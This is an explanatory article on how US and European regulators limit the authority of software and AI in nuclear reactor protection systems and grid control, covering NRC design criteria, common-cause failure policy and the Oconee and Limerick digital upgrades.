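# Regulatory limits on software authority in nuclear plants and power grids

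## How software authority is limited in plants and grids

Nuclear power plants and electric grids rely on automatic control. Instruments measure pressure, temperature, current and frequency, logic compares the readings with limits, and motors, valves and circuit breakers respond, often before an operator could read the alarm. Some of the logic is built from hard-wired relays and some is software. Regulators have had to decide which functions equipment may perform alone, what proof its owner must supply beforehand, who may connect to it, and which decisions stay with a trained person.

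Artificial intelligence reopens these matters because engineers train it on data instead of writing out its instructions. Neither the US reactor licensing rules nor the mandatory reliability standards for the US grid contains a general ban on AI. When AI is kept out of a function, the reason is usually an older requirement written with relays or ordinary software in mind. Some of these requirements are binding regulations or license conditions, and others are guidance that a company may depart from if it justifies its alternative. Whether an autonomous AI could lawfully run a function today depends on which requirements apply.

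### The NRC, FERC and NERC

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. Its main licensing rules are in Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The company that runs a plant holds the license and is responsible for what its equipment does, whether a person or an automatic system triggered the action. A vendor that knowingly provides goods or services for licensed activities, including software, can also face NRC enforcement for deliberate misconduct.

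The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the grid, which bind grid companies once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them under section 215 of the Federal Power Act. NERC also needs FERC's approval for interpretations of its standards. In one petition, NERC asked FERC to approve interpretations of requirements in four standards that FERC had already approved.

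The NRC regulates radiation safety and security at licensed facilities, while FERC and state utility commissions regulate the price of a plant's power. Section 215 covers the bulk power system, meaning the high-voltage network and the generation that keeps it stable, but not local distribution. States therefore have primary authority over the wires in a residential street and most of the solar panels and batteries connected to them. The nuclear and grid regimes meet at the plant's switchyard. NRC rules require a nuclear plant to draw offsite power through two physically independent circuits from the transmission network, so a grid failure under FERC's jurisdiction becomes a safety concern for the NRC.

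### From a sensor to the control rods

A reactor trip, or scram, stops the chain reaction by dropping control rods into the core. The NRC's *Reactor Protection System* (2008), a chapter of a training manual, covers the equipment in Combustion Engineering plants. Four separate sets of sensors measure the same quantities, including neutron power, coolant flow and steam generator pressure, and each set feeds its own channel. Inside the channel, a device called a bistable compares a reading with its set point and keeps a few small relays energized as long as the reading is acceptable. When the reading reaches the set point, the bistable cuts the current and the relay contacts open.

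The four channels feed six logic circuits, one for each possible pair. If both channels in a pair show the same quantity at its limit, the logic circuit for that pair loses power and the trip breakers open. Those breakers carry the current for the magnetic drives that hold up the rods, so the rods fall when the breakers open.

The manual's worked example shows why two channels must agree on "the same quantity". Steam leaks slowly from one steam generator into the containment building. Channel A registers high pressure in the building, and channel C then registers low pressure in the steam generator. The reactor keeps running because the two channels show different trip conditions. The rods drop only when channel D also registers low steam generator pressure, so that two channels agree.

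The protection system uses four channels so that it can tolerate a single failure even while one channel is being tested. With only one sensor, a stuck instrument could block a trip. With two sensors, either of which could trip the reactor, one false reading would shut the plant down unnecessarily. Requiring two of three sensors to agree solves both problems until technicians test a channel. Testing puts that channel in the tripped state, so a single false reading from either of the others would trip the reactor. A fourth channel lets technicians bypass the one being tested and keep two-out-of-three logic. Having spare copies of a function so that no single failure defeats it is called redundancy. The design is also fail-safe, because a complete loss of power to the protection system opens the breakers.

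Plants by Westinghouse, another reactor vendor, achieve the same result with a different layout. According to the *Westinghouse RPS System Description*, two parallel logic trains receive the channel signals, and either train can drop the rods by itself. At the time of that description, about 70% of these plants had solid-state logic, while about 85% still processed their sensor signals with analog equipment. The NRC reviews the whole chain, whatever its technology. *Reactor Trip System*, a chapter of the plan NRC reviewers follow, covers the system from sensors to actuation devices and expressly includes software and firmware.

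A reactor trip does not need anyone's prior approval, and the law would not allow a design that waited for it. Part 50 contains the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which were still in force in August 2026. Under Criterion 20, the protection system must "initiate automatically" the systems that keep the fuel within its limits. The NRC extended this principle after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Its *Acceptance Criteria and Guidelines for Instrumentation and Control Systems Important to Safety* (2007) includes requirements that pressurized water reactors automatically start their backup feedwater and that plants automatically seal nonessential pipes through the containment wall.

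This authority is mostly limited to actions that move the reactor toward shutdown. One trip in the Combustion Engineering design has a movable set point about 10 percentage points above current reactor power. The set point falls automatically with power, but when power rises, an operator has to press buttons to raise it in steps, up to a ceiling of 106.5%. Taking a channel out of service for testing requires a key, and plants keep only one key available for each type of trip. Containment valves that closed automatically must not reopen merely because someone resets the signal. As an exception, a few trips switch off automatically at power levels where they serve no purpose. With narrow exceptions, the NRC requires the plant's owner to file a report whenever the protection system actuates.

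### From a meter to a power plant

Protective relays are the fastest automatic equipment on the grid. A relay measures current and voltage on a line, and when the readings match a short circuit, it signals breakers to disconnect the line, typically within about a tenth of a second. Operators take no part because they could not act that quickly.

Balancing supply with demand is slower work. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), which is explanatory and creates no obligations, compares the grid to a water utility whose pumping stations fill connected tanks. The water level represents frequency, nominally 60 hertz in North America, and it drops when demand exceeds supply. Most generating units have a governor, a device that responds to the drop immediately by making the unit inject more energy, without a message from a control center.

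Automatic generation control works above the governors. A balancing authority, the organization that matches generation to demand in one area, runs it from its control center. Meters on the lines to neighboring areas supply one input and a frequency meter supplies the other. From them a computer calculates the area control error (ACE), in megawatts. Leaving aside a small correction for metering error,

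ACE = (actual interchange − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency).

Interchange is the net flow of power out of the area. B, the frequency bias, is a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz that sets the area's share in supporting the common frequency. Suppose an area has sold 100 megawatts to its neighbors but only 80 are flowing out, B is −50, and the frequency is 59.98 hertz. The interchange part of ACE is −20 and the frequency part is −10, so the area is 30 megawatts short. The computer then signals selected power plants to raise their output and checks the result in the next readings. This is closed-loop control, in which software acts on equipment without waiting for a person to approve. System operators monitor ACE and step in with purchases, sales or changes in demand when the loop cannot hold it within limits.

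NERC's standards once required this loop. Under *Standard BAL-005-0 — Automatic Generation Control* (2005), since revised, a balancing authority had to run automatic generation control continuously unless doing so harmed reliability, and had to calculate ACE at least every six seconds. Manual control was the fallback if the software stopped working.

### Safety-related equipment and the rest

A reactor trip and an automatic generation control signal both take effect without approval, but the standard of proof a protection system must meet depends on its legal class. A design basis event is an accident or disturbance that a plant must be designed to handle. The NRC defines equipment as safety-related if the plant relies on it during and after such an event for at least one of three purposes: keeping the reactor's coolant system intact, shutting the reactor down and keeping it shut down, or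 preventing or limiting a release that could expose people offsite to significant radiation. The reactor protection system meets this definition, but the controls that regulate the turbine in normal operation generally do not.

Quality requirements rise with the equipment's class. Under a regulation that the NRC's reviewers apply to all instrumentation and control, reactor equipment must meet standards "commensurate with the importance of the safety function". The NRC has also written IEEE 603, an engineering society's standard, into its regulations for safety systems in newer plants. Most of IEEE 603 does not apply to ordinary plant controls, but its independence clause covers every control system and requires that a failure in the ordinary equipment not disable the safety equipment. Criterion 24 also requires the plant to separate protection from control, and Combustion Engineering met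 it by giving each its own detectors.

A company may therefore use far less thoroughly proven software in a non-safety controller than in a protection system, so long as the software's failure leaves protection intact. This makes AI easier to introduce in non-safety controllers, but restrictions still apply because a non-safety system can upset a running plant and can fall under cyber security rules.

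### Limits on reliability, access and staffing

The rules limit what software may do in three ways. Reliability limits cover what an owner must prove, access limits cover who or what may reach the equipment, and staffing limits cover which decisions a qualified person must make.

Reactor protection systems must meet strict reliability requirements. Under Criterion 21, no single failure may disable the protection function, and technicians must be able to test the system while the reactor runs. Criterion 22 requires designers to use diversity, meaning different ways of doing the same job, as far as is practical. Criterion 23 covers failure into a safe state. The NRC's page *Digital Instrumentation and Controls (I&C)* also lists deterministic behavior as a fundamental design principle, meaning that the same inputs produce the same outputs in a predictable time, and simplicity as a supporting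 attribute. The NRC has a separate policy for common-cause failures in software, in which one defect disables several redundant channels together.

None of Criteria 20 to 24 mentions software. They set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and serve as guidance for other types, and the NRC allows departures that an applicant identifies and justifies. Still, the criteria suit a fixed rule much better than a trained model. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (NUREG-2261, May 2023) distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from autonomy, in which training on data determines both when the system acts and what it does. Its example of automation is a reactor protection system that actuates when a measurement passes its limit.

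An engineer can read a set point, dispute it and test the equipment on either side of it, but a trained model has no such number to check. A model frozen after training will probably be deterministic, giving the same answer to the same readings every time, but its response to untested readings may still be unknown. This matters most in severe accidents, because plants have produced little data on them. The obstacle to using AI in a protection system is therefore the burden of proof. Relays already act without permission, as Criterion 20 requires, so that cannot be the objection to AI.

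Access limits work differently, since they can legally bar software from connecting to equipment however well it performs. The bypass keys in the protection cabinets are a simple physical example, and Criterion 24 limits the links between protection and control systems. For networks, the NRC has a cyber security rule, and NERC has its mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. An AI model on a distant company's servers that needed a live link to a plant or control center would run into this kind of limit first.

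Staffing rules reserve certain decisions for people. Criterion 19 requires a control room from which people can operate the plant safely in normal and accident conditions. Reactor licenses let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, which the NRC defines as apparatus that directly affects the reactor's reactivity or power level. NERC's standards require certified operators in the positions that run the grid in real time.

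A function can satisfy one limit and fail another. The reactor trip has the heaviest burden of proof in the plant, but it acts without an operator. Decision support, in which software advises and a person acts, leaves the operator's role unchanged, and its owner has much less to prove because someone checks the advice. But useful advice requires live plant or grid data, so the access rules apply.

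### The NRC's autonomy levels

The 2023 strategic plan also contains the NRC's own scale for how far AI might go in commercial nuclear activities.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does | Could it affect plant safety, security or control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | People or conventional equipment | Nothing; no AI in use | Not applicable |
| 1, Insight | A person, with machine assistance | Optimizes, guides operations or automates business processes | No |
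| 2, Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations | Makes recommendations | Yes |
| 3, Operation | The machine, under human supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations | Yes |
| 4, Fully autonomous | The machine, without human intervention | Operates, controls and adapts without reliance on human oversight | Yes |

Decision support ends at Level 2, and closed-loop control begins at Level 3. The NRC expects that higher levels may need greater regulatory scrutiny because they rely less on people. The scale ranks only AI, so a conventional reactor protection system, which follows fixed rules, belongs at Level 0 even though it shuts down a reactor without human intervention. A high level therefore reflects both a departure from predefined rules and less human control.

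The levels have no legal force. The NRC calls them notional, and its binding requirements appear only in laws, regulations, licenses and orders, not in NUREG documents such as the plan. A reactor owner cannot obtain permission for "Level 3", and the table does not prohibit Level 4. The agency intended to build on the levels with a regulatory framework for AI-enabled autonomous operations, a task listed in its *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*. The framework would cover degrees of autonomy, staffing and remote operation. A contractor's final report on its technical basis was scheduled for the first quarter of fiscal year 2027, which ends in December 2026. Any guidance or rule would come later, and the agency set no date for it.

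The newer *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders, September 2025), issued by the NRC's chief AI officer, does not include the scale. It covers the agency's own use of AI, such as drafting documents and preparing inspections. Following an executive order of September 29, 2026, the agency is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies. The new name does not change the licensing requirements.

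## The NRC's policy on software faults shared by redundant channels

A four-channel trip system can lose two channels and still shut the reactor down, provided the failures have separate causes. But a company that replaces the four channels' analog electronics with computers normally loads the same program into all of them. Any defect in that program exists in every channel and can disable them all in a common-cause failure.

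In 1993, the NRC adopted a policy on common-cause failure in digital instrumentation and control, the computer-based equipment that measures plant conditions and acts on them. The NRC made the policy more flexible in May 2023. The policy does not mention AI, but it would apply to a trained model running in a protection system as it does to any other program.

### Why extra channels do not help

Suppose each of the four channels fails to respond on 1 demand in 1,000, so p = 0.001, and any two working channels can trip the reactor. The trip fails only if at least three channels fail together. If the failures are independent, the probability is

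4p³(1 − p) + p⁴ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁹,

or about 4 in a billion. The 4 in the first term counts the ways to pick which three channels fail.

If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables all four channels, that cause arises with probability 0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵. The voting logic cannot help, because no working channels remain. The trip then fails about 1 time in 100,000, some 2,500 times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. Adding a fifth identical channel would not change this figure. Making each channel ten times as reliable would reduce it only tenfold, compared with a thousandfold if failures were independent.

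If a backup of a different design fails 1 time in 100 and shares no cause of failure with the main system, both fail together about 1 time in 10 million. Even this mediocre backup reduces the risk by a factor of 100, which no number of identical channels could do. But the gain depends on the two systems not sharing causes of failure. If one in ten of the main system's common-cause failures also disabled the backup, the combined figure would be about 1 in a million, and making the backup itself more reliable would barely change it.

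Analog channels can also fail from a shared cause. But when the NRC published a method for analyzing computer-based protection systems, it noted that designers of analog channels could usually assume such failures came from slow processes such as corrosion or premature wear. These hardware failures are often spread out in time, according to *Defense against common mode failures in protection system design*, so technicians may find the first one before the others follow. A software defect does nothing until particular inputs trigger it, and because the four channels watch the same reactor, they receive nearly the same inputs at nearly the same moment.

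Testing reveals less about software than about analog circuits. Benner and Arndt (2021), in *How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure*, explain that engineers can test an analog circuit at a sample of points and use physics to predict how it behaves in between. A minor programming error can cause unexpected behavior that physical models don't predict. In the 1990s, the NRC therefore began relying on checks that the developer had followed a disciplined process, with testing as confirmation. A good process reduces the number of defects but doesn't show how many remain.

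Statistics cannot easily fill the gap either. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, a company needs roughly 300,000 realistic trial demands without a failure. To show that it fails less than once in a billion, the company needs about 3 billion. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They concluded the same about systems that combine several separately written programs, because nobody can verify by experiment that those programs fail independently.

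### Do independently written programs fail independently?

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority result. If the versions fail independently, the chance that all N fail on the same input is roughly a single version's failure rate raised to the Nth power.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections, check them against a list of geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch an interceptor.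 The students could consult textbooks but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. For each case a program had to produce 241 intermediate and final results, and a single discrepancy counted as a failure. Six programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But more than one program failed on substantially more cases than would be expected if the programs failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed together. This may be because the students found similar parts of the problem difficult. In a questionnaire,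 they named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest.

Knight and Leveson's programmers were students, most with only a few months of work experience, and the program was small. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* describes a second experiment, in which researchers found 61 distinct faults in 20 programs. Fewer than 12% of the faults were correlated across versions, but some of those appeared in as many as 14 programs. Most were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the shared specification.

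Diversity is still useful despite the results of both experiments, because a second program that fails on mostly different inputs protects far better than a copy. But a designer cannot multiply the two failure rates together, as the calculation above did for the backup, without evidence that the two programs have little in common. The issue has become current again because language models make extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many AI-written versions of one specification. Versions from the same model could well have more faults in common than the students' programs did.

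### The Turkey Point sequencers

Turkey Point, a nuclear plant in Florida, provides a real example. It has two reactors, each with two redundant trains of emergency equipment, and a load sequencer controls each train. When an accident signal arrives, the sequencer starts pumps and other equipment in a set order. If offsite power is lost, it first clears the electrical supply and waits for a diesel generator. In late 1991 the plant installed four new sequencers built on programmable controllers, all with the same logic.

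During a test on November 3, 1994, one sequencer failed to start its safety injection pump, which forces cooling water into the reactor. In an event report to the NRC, *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995), the plant's owner traced the failure to the sequencer's self-test feature. In automatic mode the sequencer tested itself continuously, in a cycle of about sixteen hours. A real emergency signal was supposed to stop the test and release the equipment. But in five of the test steps, once fifteen seconds had passed, a latch kept blocking the output even after the test signal cleared.

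All four sequencers had the defect, and each was inoperable for about five hours in every sixteen while the self-test ran. The owner calculated a 25% chance that a given sequencer would not respond to an accident signal from its own train. Both trains could have failed together 1 time in 4 if their self-tests had been in step, or 1 time in 16 if the tests had drifted at random. Both figures are far higher than the 4 in a billion calculated above for independent failures.

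The defect mattered only for accidents without a loss of offsite power, and it disappeared when technicians switched the self-test off. It went unnoticed for almost three years. The designer and the independent verifier had both missed how the blocking signals interacted with the test logic, and nobody had tested the response to real signals in every test step. The later review found two more timing errors, outside the self-test. One could keep the containment spray pumps from starting automatically if a pressure signal arrived within a particular 60-millisecond window. The other could stop breakers from reconnecting part of the plant's safety equipment if an accident signal came between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a power loss.

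The NRC cited the plant for inadequate design control, as Goldberg noted in the owner's *Reply to a Notice of Violation* (1995). NRC inspectors also found that the plant had been notified of a problem with a sequencer's automatic test at another plant but had reviewed the notice too narrowly.

### The policy of 1993 and its 2023 revision

In 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to examine their designs for shared failures. When vendors later proposed computer-based protection for a new generation of reactors, the NRC's staff had to decide whether to treat software errors the same way. By 1992 a draft position treated software design errors as "credible common-mode failures", an older term for shared failures, according to the National Academies. The staff issued its paper, SECY-93-087, in April 1993, and in July the Commission approved an amended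 version in a memorandum, SRM-SECY-93-087. The memorandum's text, which the NRC reprinted for a public meeting in 2022, has four positions. Benner and Arndt recount that a National Research Council committee endorsed the basic approach in 1997.

The 2023 memorandum, SRM-SECY-22-0076, has the same four-part layout. The NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems* shows the Commission's edits to the staff's draft.

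| Point | 1993 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the defense in depth and diversity of the proposed system and show that it addresses common-cause failures | Assess the whole facility with the new system in it, in proportion to the system's risk significance |
| 2 | Analyze each failure for each event in the plant's accident analysis, by best-estimate methods | Analyze each failure by best-estimate methods, a risk-informed approach, or both |
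| 3 | If the failure could disable a safety function, provide a diverse means of performing that function or another one | Show that the failure is reasonably prevented or mitigated, or is not risk significant; otherwise provide a diverse means |
| 4 | Provide independent, diverse displays and manual controls in the main control room for critical safety functions | The same, for "risk-informed critical safety functions"; the applicant may propose another approach if the design is equally safe |

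Defense in depth means successive layers of protection, each able to hold if the one before it fails. The main change in 2023 was to point 3. The 1993 text always required a diverse means when a shared failure could disable a safety function. The new text lets a company omit one by showing that other measures are adequate or that the failure adds little risk.

Both texts rest on the Commission's 1993 decision to treat common-cause failures in digital systems as beyond design-basis events. A plant must be able to cope with these failures, but regulators consider them too unlikely to require an analysis as conservative as the one for a pipe break. Analysts may therefore use best-estimate methods. For each accident in the safety analysis, they assume that the shared defect disables the digital system just as the accident begins. They then start the calculation from realistic temperatures, pressures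 and power levels instead of the worst permitted ones, and include equipment that the defect does not affect. They need not add a further unrelated accident.

Under the risk-informed path, the company uses a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the core. In *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, Dorman (2022), then the NRC's executive director for operations, asked the Commission to allow this, arguing that digital design methods, NRC guidance and risk models had matured. But the staff did not accept estimates of how likely a digital common-cause failure is, because there was too little experience to justify a number. A company would therefore normally assume that the failure happens and calculate how much the plant's risk would rise.

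That assumption makes it hard for a reactor trip function to qualify. If a plant needed a trip once a year, the main system always failed, the backup failed 1 time in 100, and every double failure damaged the core, the added risk would be 0.01 per year, 10,000 times the NRC's threshold of one in a million. Real plants have other ways to avoid core damage, so the true figure would be lower, but a trip function would still need very strong backup protection to pass. The path is more useful for functions that a plant rarely needs or can easily do without.

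A diverse means can be automatic, or it can be manual if the analysis shows that an operator has time to act. It need not be safety-related if its quality is good enough. Many plants already have one candidate, a separate system for an anticipated transient without scram, an upset in which the control rods fail to drop.

Point 4 requires manual controls even when automatic backups exist. The staff listed the functions these controls should cover at today's reactors: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat, keeping enough coolant in the reactor, and isolating and preserving the containment building. In 1993 the staff wanted the controls to be safety-grade and hardwired, but the Commission dropped the safety-grade requirement and left hardwiring to case-by-case judgment. In 2022 the industry asked to apply risk analysis to this point as well. Dorman's staff thought this impractical, because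 without independent controls the operators could not step in when the digital system failed, but the Commission added wording that lets an applicant propose another approach.

### What reviewers check

NRC staff apply the policy through *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (Revision 9, May 2024), which is guidance for reviewers, not a regulation.

Reviewers first consider how important the equipment is to safety. A reactor trip system has high safety significance and always needs a detailed assessment. The chiller that cools the control room is also safety-related, but it can receive a less rigorous review because operators have other ways to manage the temperature. Equipment in the lowest category does not need the detailed assessment if it has no link to more important equipment and its failure would do no serious harm. Plants can make some lower-risk changes without the NRC's prior approval.

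A company then has several ways to remove a possible shared failure from further consideration. It can build diversity into the digital system, with each part able to perform the whole safety function alone. Those parts must not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat that function, or engineering tools whose failure could affect them all.

It can also rely on testing, but only if the design is simple enough. The tests must cover "every possible combination of inputs", every possible sequence of them, every logic path and every change of operating mode. For analog signals, they must cover the full range of values as well as readings beyond either end.

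Other techniques need a technical justification. The example in the guidance is a watchdog timer, which does not depend on the system's software and puts the equipment in its safe state if the computer stops working properly. For less important equipment, a company can argue from the quality of the design process and from operating experience that a shared failure is very unlikely, but it cannot use this argument for a trip system.

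If the shared failure has not been ruled out, reviewers assess its consequences. On the best-estimate path, an expected upset combined with the shared failure may not cause a dose above 10% of the NRC's guideline values or breach the reactor's coolant system. For a rarer accident, the dose may not exceed the full guideline values, and the coolant system and containment must hold. On the risk-informed path, a failure counts as not risk significant if it adds less than one core damage event per million years and less than one large early release per 10 million years, in which case ordinary design and verification are enough.

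NRC reviewers also consider what happens if the shared defect makes the equipment act when it should not. If the emergency cooling system starts only partially but the display shows success, operators may take longer to sort out the problem than if the system had not started at all. For manual controls, reviewers check that operators have procedures and training, that the actions are feasible in the time available, and that the controls connect downstream of anything the shared defect could disable.

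### The industry's case and the NRC's reply

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade association, wanted the policy to go further. Campbell (2022), writing for the institute in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, argued that the NRC wrote the 1993 policy when nuclear plants had little experience with digital controls and the industry lacked software standards. Thirty years later it had both, and aviation, automotive and chemical companies routinely used digital safety systems. One utility told the institute that upgrades to digital feedwater and turbine controls had cut the reactor trips linked to those systems by 74% to 95%. These were non-safety systems, so the figures show that digital controls can make a plant run more smoothly, but they are weak evidence of how often a protection system would fail when needed.

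Campbell's argument about requirements errors is harder to dismiss. Research on events at nuclear plants had found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributor. If the main system and its backup follow the same wrong requirement, both will do the wrong thing, even if their hardware and code differ. The 20-program experiment supports this, since both of its difficult shared faults came from ambiguities in the specification. Campbell added that diverse equipment costs money and adds complexity, which aviation experts had linked to accidents. The institute preferred modern hazard analysis. In one trial, engineering teams used it to find defects that traditional defense-in-depth analysis had failed to address in some digital designs. The teams did not know about the defects beforehand.

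Turkey Point is a partial counterexample. The requirement there, that the self-test give way to a real signal, was correct, but engineers made an error when they turned it into logic. A second team with a different design might not have made the same mistake. Hazard analysis might also have caught it, so the case supports using both methods, which Campbell also accepted.

The NRC accepted much of the argument. It allowed measures other than diversity and let risk analysis determine how much proof a company must supply. But it did not accept that good engineering could eliminate the problem. When the institute objected that assuming failure was certain would distort risk results, the NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* repeated that available data did not support best-estimate probabilities, though reviewers could accept a conservative value below 1 with a sound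 justification. The staff also wrote that "one cannot ensure the design is completely free" from common-cause failure, and that a company which reduces diversity must therefore justify its confidence in the design. The NRC agreed with the institute on a smaller point and added the watchdog timer to the guidance.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2022), which reviews safety matters for the Commission, found Dorman's proposal reasonable. Its letter also listed kinds of failure that software introduces, such as a processor locking up silently or not finishing its safety calculations within its time cycle. For that reason the committee wanted manual backups for shutdown and emergency cooling that do not depend on software. It asked the Commission to confirm that the parts of the 1993 policy the proposal did not change still applied.

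### Finland, France and the United Kingdom

In November 2009 the Finnish, French and UK nuclear regulators issued a joint statement on the EPR, a reactor designed by the French company Areva that was then under construction in Finland and France and under review in Britain. They objected that the original design linked the safety systems too closely to the ordinary control systems. A safety system that protects against a failure of the controls should not fail along with them. Areva and the plants' owners agreed to change the design, and the British version gained a backup protection system that uses no computers.

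British assessors also limit the failure rates a company may claim. Their principles treat 1 common-cause failure in 100,000 demands as about the best claim that data can support, even for a simple system, and they expect weaker claims for complex or novel ones. For any single software-based system, UK and other European regulators have urged extreme caution about claims of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The practical effect resembles that of the NRC's policy. If a plant needs a trip to fail less than once in 10 million demands, it cannot rely on better software alone and has to add a second system of a different kind.

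### A learned model in a trip function

Suppose a company wanted the trip system to use a neural network trained to recognize a developing accident, instead of comparing readings with set points. If all four channels used the same network, they would run identical software, which the NRC names as a source of vulnerability. The design would need the full assessment because the trip system has high safety significance.

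The company could not rule out a shared fault by testing. A conventional channel compares one reading with one limit, and if the instrument reports 4,096 possible values, a technician can check them all. A network that weighs ten such readings together has about 10³⁶ possible combinations, even without considering their order in time. Giving each channel a different network would help only if the networks failed on different accidents. Networks trained on data from the same simulator would all be affected by its errors, much as the student programmers were all affected by the difficulties of one specification. The simulator could itself count as a shared engineering tool.

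The risk-informed path would not offer much relief either, since regulators have also concluded that they cannot yet quantify how often an AI component will fail. The company would have to assume that the network fails whenever the plant needs it, so the network's opacity would not make the results of this part of the analysis any worse.

The company's remaining option is to put the network in the main channels and keep a conventional trip as a diverse backup. The backup would need different sensors or logic where necessary and enough quality to handle the accidents in the safety analysis. Operators would keep independent displays and manual controls unless the company proved another arrangement equally safe. The company would also have to analyze what happens if the network trips the reactor or starts emergency equipment unnecessarily.

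The 2023 policy does not forbid this design, but the design would still have to meet the separate requirements for testability, quality and predictable behavior, and the company would pay for a conventional protection system as well as the network. A more modest arrangement would leave the existing trip system in control and let the network only order additional, earlier shutdowns. The set points would still protect the reactor if the network missed an accident, and the main new risk would be unnecessary trips.

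## Replacing a reactor's protection system with software

Two license amendments show what the policy on common-cause failure requires when a company installs computers in a reactor's protection system. The NRC approved one for Oconee, in South Carolina, in January 2010 and the other for Limerick, in Pennsylvania, in January 2026. An amendment changes the operating license, so the company needs the NRC's approval before it can rely on the new equipment.

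Under 10 CFR 50.59, companies make many smaller changes to their plants without prior NRC approval, provided they judge that each change passes eight tests. In November 2026 the NRC proposed deleting guidance that companies had interpreted as barring them from changing protection systems this way.

### Oconee

Duke Energy's Oconee station has three reactors and opened in 1973 with analog protection equipment. Duke wanted to replace the reactor protection system and the engineered safeguards protection system together. The safeguards system injects cooling water when pressure in the reactor coolant system falls too low, and isolates and cools the reactor building when pressure there rises too high. Duke chose Teleperm XS, a computer platform from Areva. The NRC had concluded in May 2000 that US plants could apply to use it.

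The new protection system trips the reactor when two of its four channels agree. The channels are physically separate and read the plant's existing sensors. The safeguards system acts when two of its three channels agree. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a loss of power trips the reactor but does not start the emergency equipment. The software can also exclude a sensor that it identifies as faulty, which prevents unnecessary trips. *Duke Upgrades to Digital I&C at Oconee* (Nuclear News, 2011) reported that Duke added diverse actuation systems for high-pressure and low-pressure injection to protect against a shared software defect.

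Duke first applied in 2006 but withdrew the request because Areva was still designing the Oconee software and hardware, and the NRC wanted to see final documents. Duke applied again in January 2008, and the review took two years. Duke sent the NRC 142 documents and 16 supplements, and NRC staff made four audits, two of them at Areva's test site in Germany. The NRC had never reviewed a complete digital replacement, and its approval of the platform was out of date because Areva had changed the product since 2000. But Nuclear Engineering International attributed most of the delay to Duke and Areva, which had departed from long-standing guidance without giving the NRC enough information to judge their alternatives. For example, Areva wanted to check the software with a simulation tool instead of validation testing, but the NRC had not reviewed the tool and would not accept it. The NRC eventually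 accepted factory acceptance tests.

The approval came with 40 items for inspectors to follow up, and some problems appeared only later. Simulator training and system tests showed that the diverse backups could change how operators should run the equipment. The designers had also not fully considered how technicians would test the system online while keeping its protection available. NRC reviewers had missed this because they did not yet have the test procedures.

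Areva finished installing the digital protection systems at Unit 1 in 2011, Unit 3 in 2012 and Unit 2 in December 2013. WFAE (2011), a North Carolina radio station, put the cost at about $250 million for all three reactors.

### Limerick

Other companies were slow to follow. *Safety Related Instrumentation Control Pilot Upgrade* (2024), a report on the Limerick project for the US Department of Energy, attributes this to the regulatory and financial risk that companies saw in being the first to use a new NRC review process. That process lets the NRC approve a design before the company has built and tested the final software, and it might have allowed Oconee's 2006 application to succeed.

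Constellation, which owns Limerick, filed its request on September 26, 2022. The NRC accepted it for review that December and issued the amendments on January 2, 2026, 39 months after the filing. Oconee's successful application had taken 24 months.

Limerick's two boiling water reactors will have a single digital plant protection system in place of several analog safety systems. The NRC (2026) described this as the first such consolidation it had authorized at an operating plant. Constellation claims more broadly that Limerick's is the first large-scale digital safety upgrade at an operating US plant, but Oconee had one earlier.

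When one digital system takes over functions that separate systems used to perform, a common-cause failure can affect the equipment of all of them. NRC staff noted this in 2024 when they revised their review guidance. Limerick's protection against such a failure is a diverse protection system that runs on Ovation, the plant's distributed control system, which is not safety-related. *I&C Insights from the Limerick Safety Related Systems Upgrade Project* (Schumacher, 2024) describes plans to use Ovation also for the plant's defenses against a failed scram and for new "automated operator aids", which will carry out some safety-system operations for the operators. Ordinary control software therefore gains some authority over safety equipment.

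Constellation had to work out what would still function if the main protection system failed. Before applying for the license amendment, it asked the NRC to finish reviewing that analysis by August 2022, but it later withdrew the request and left the analysis to be reviewed with the amendment. During these exchanges, Constellation found that the trip on high reactor water level, though independent of the new protection system, used a programmable logic controller. Because that controller runs its own software, it needs more justification as a backup than a relay would.

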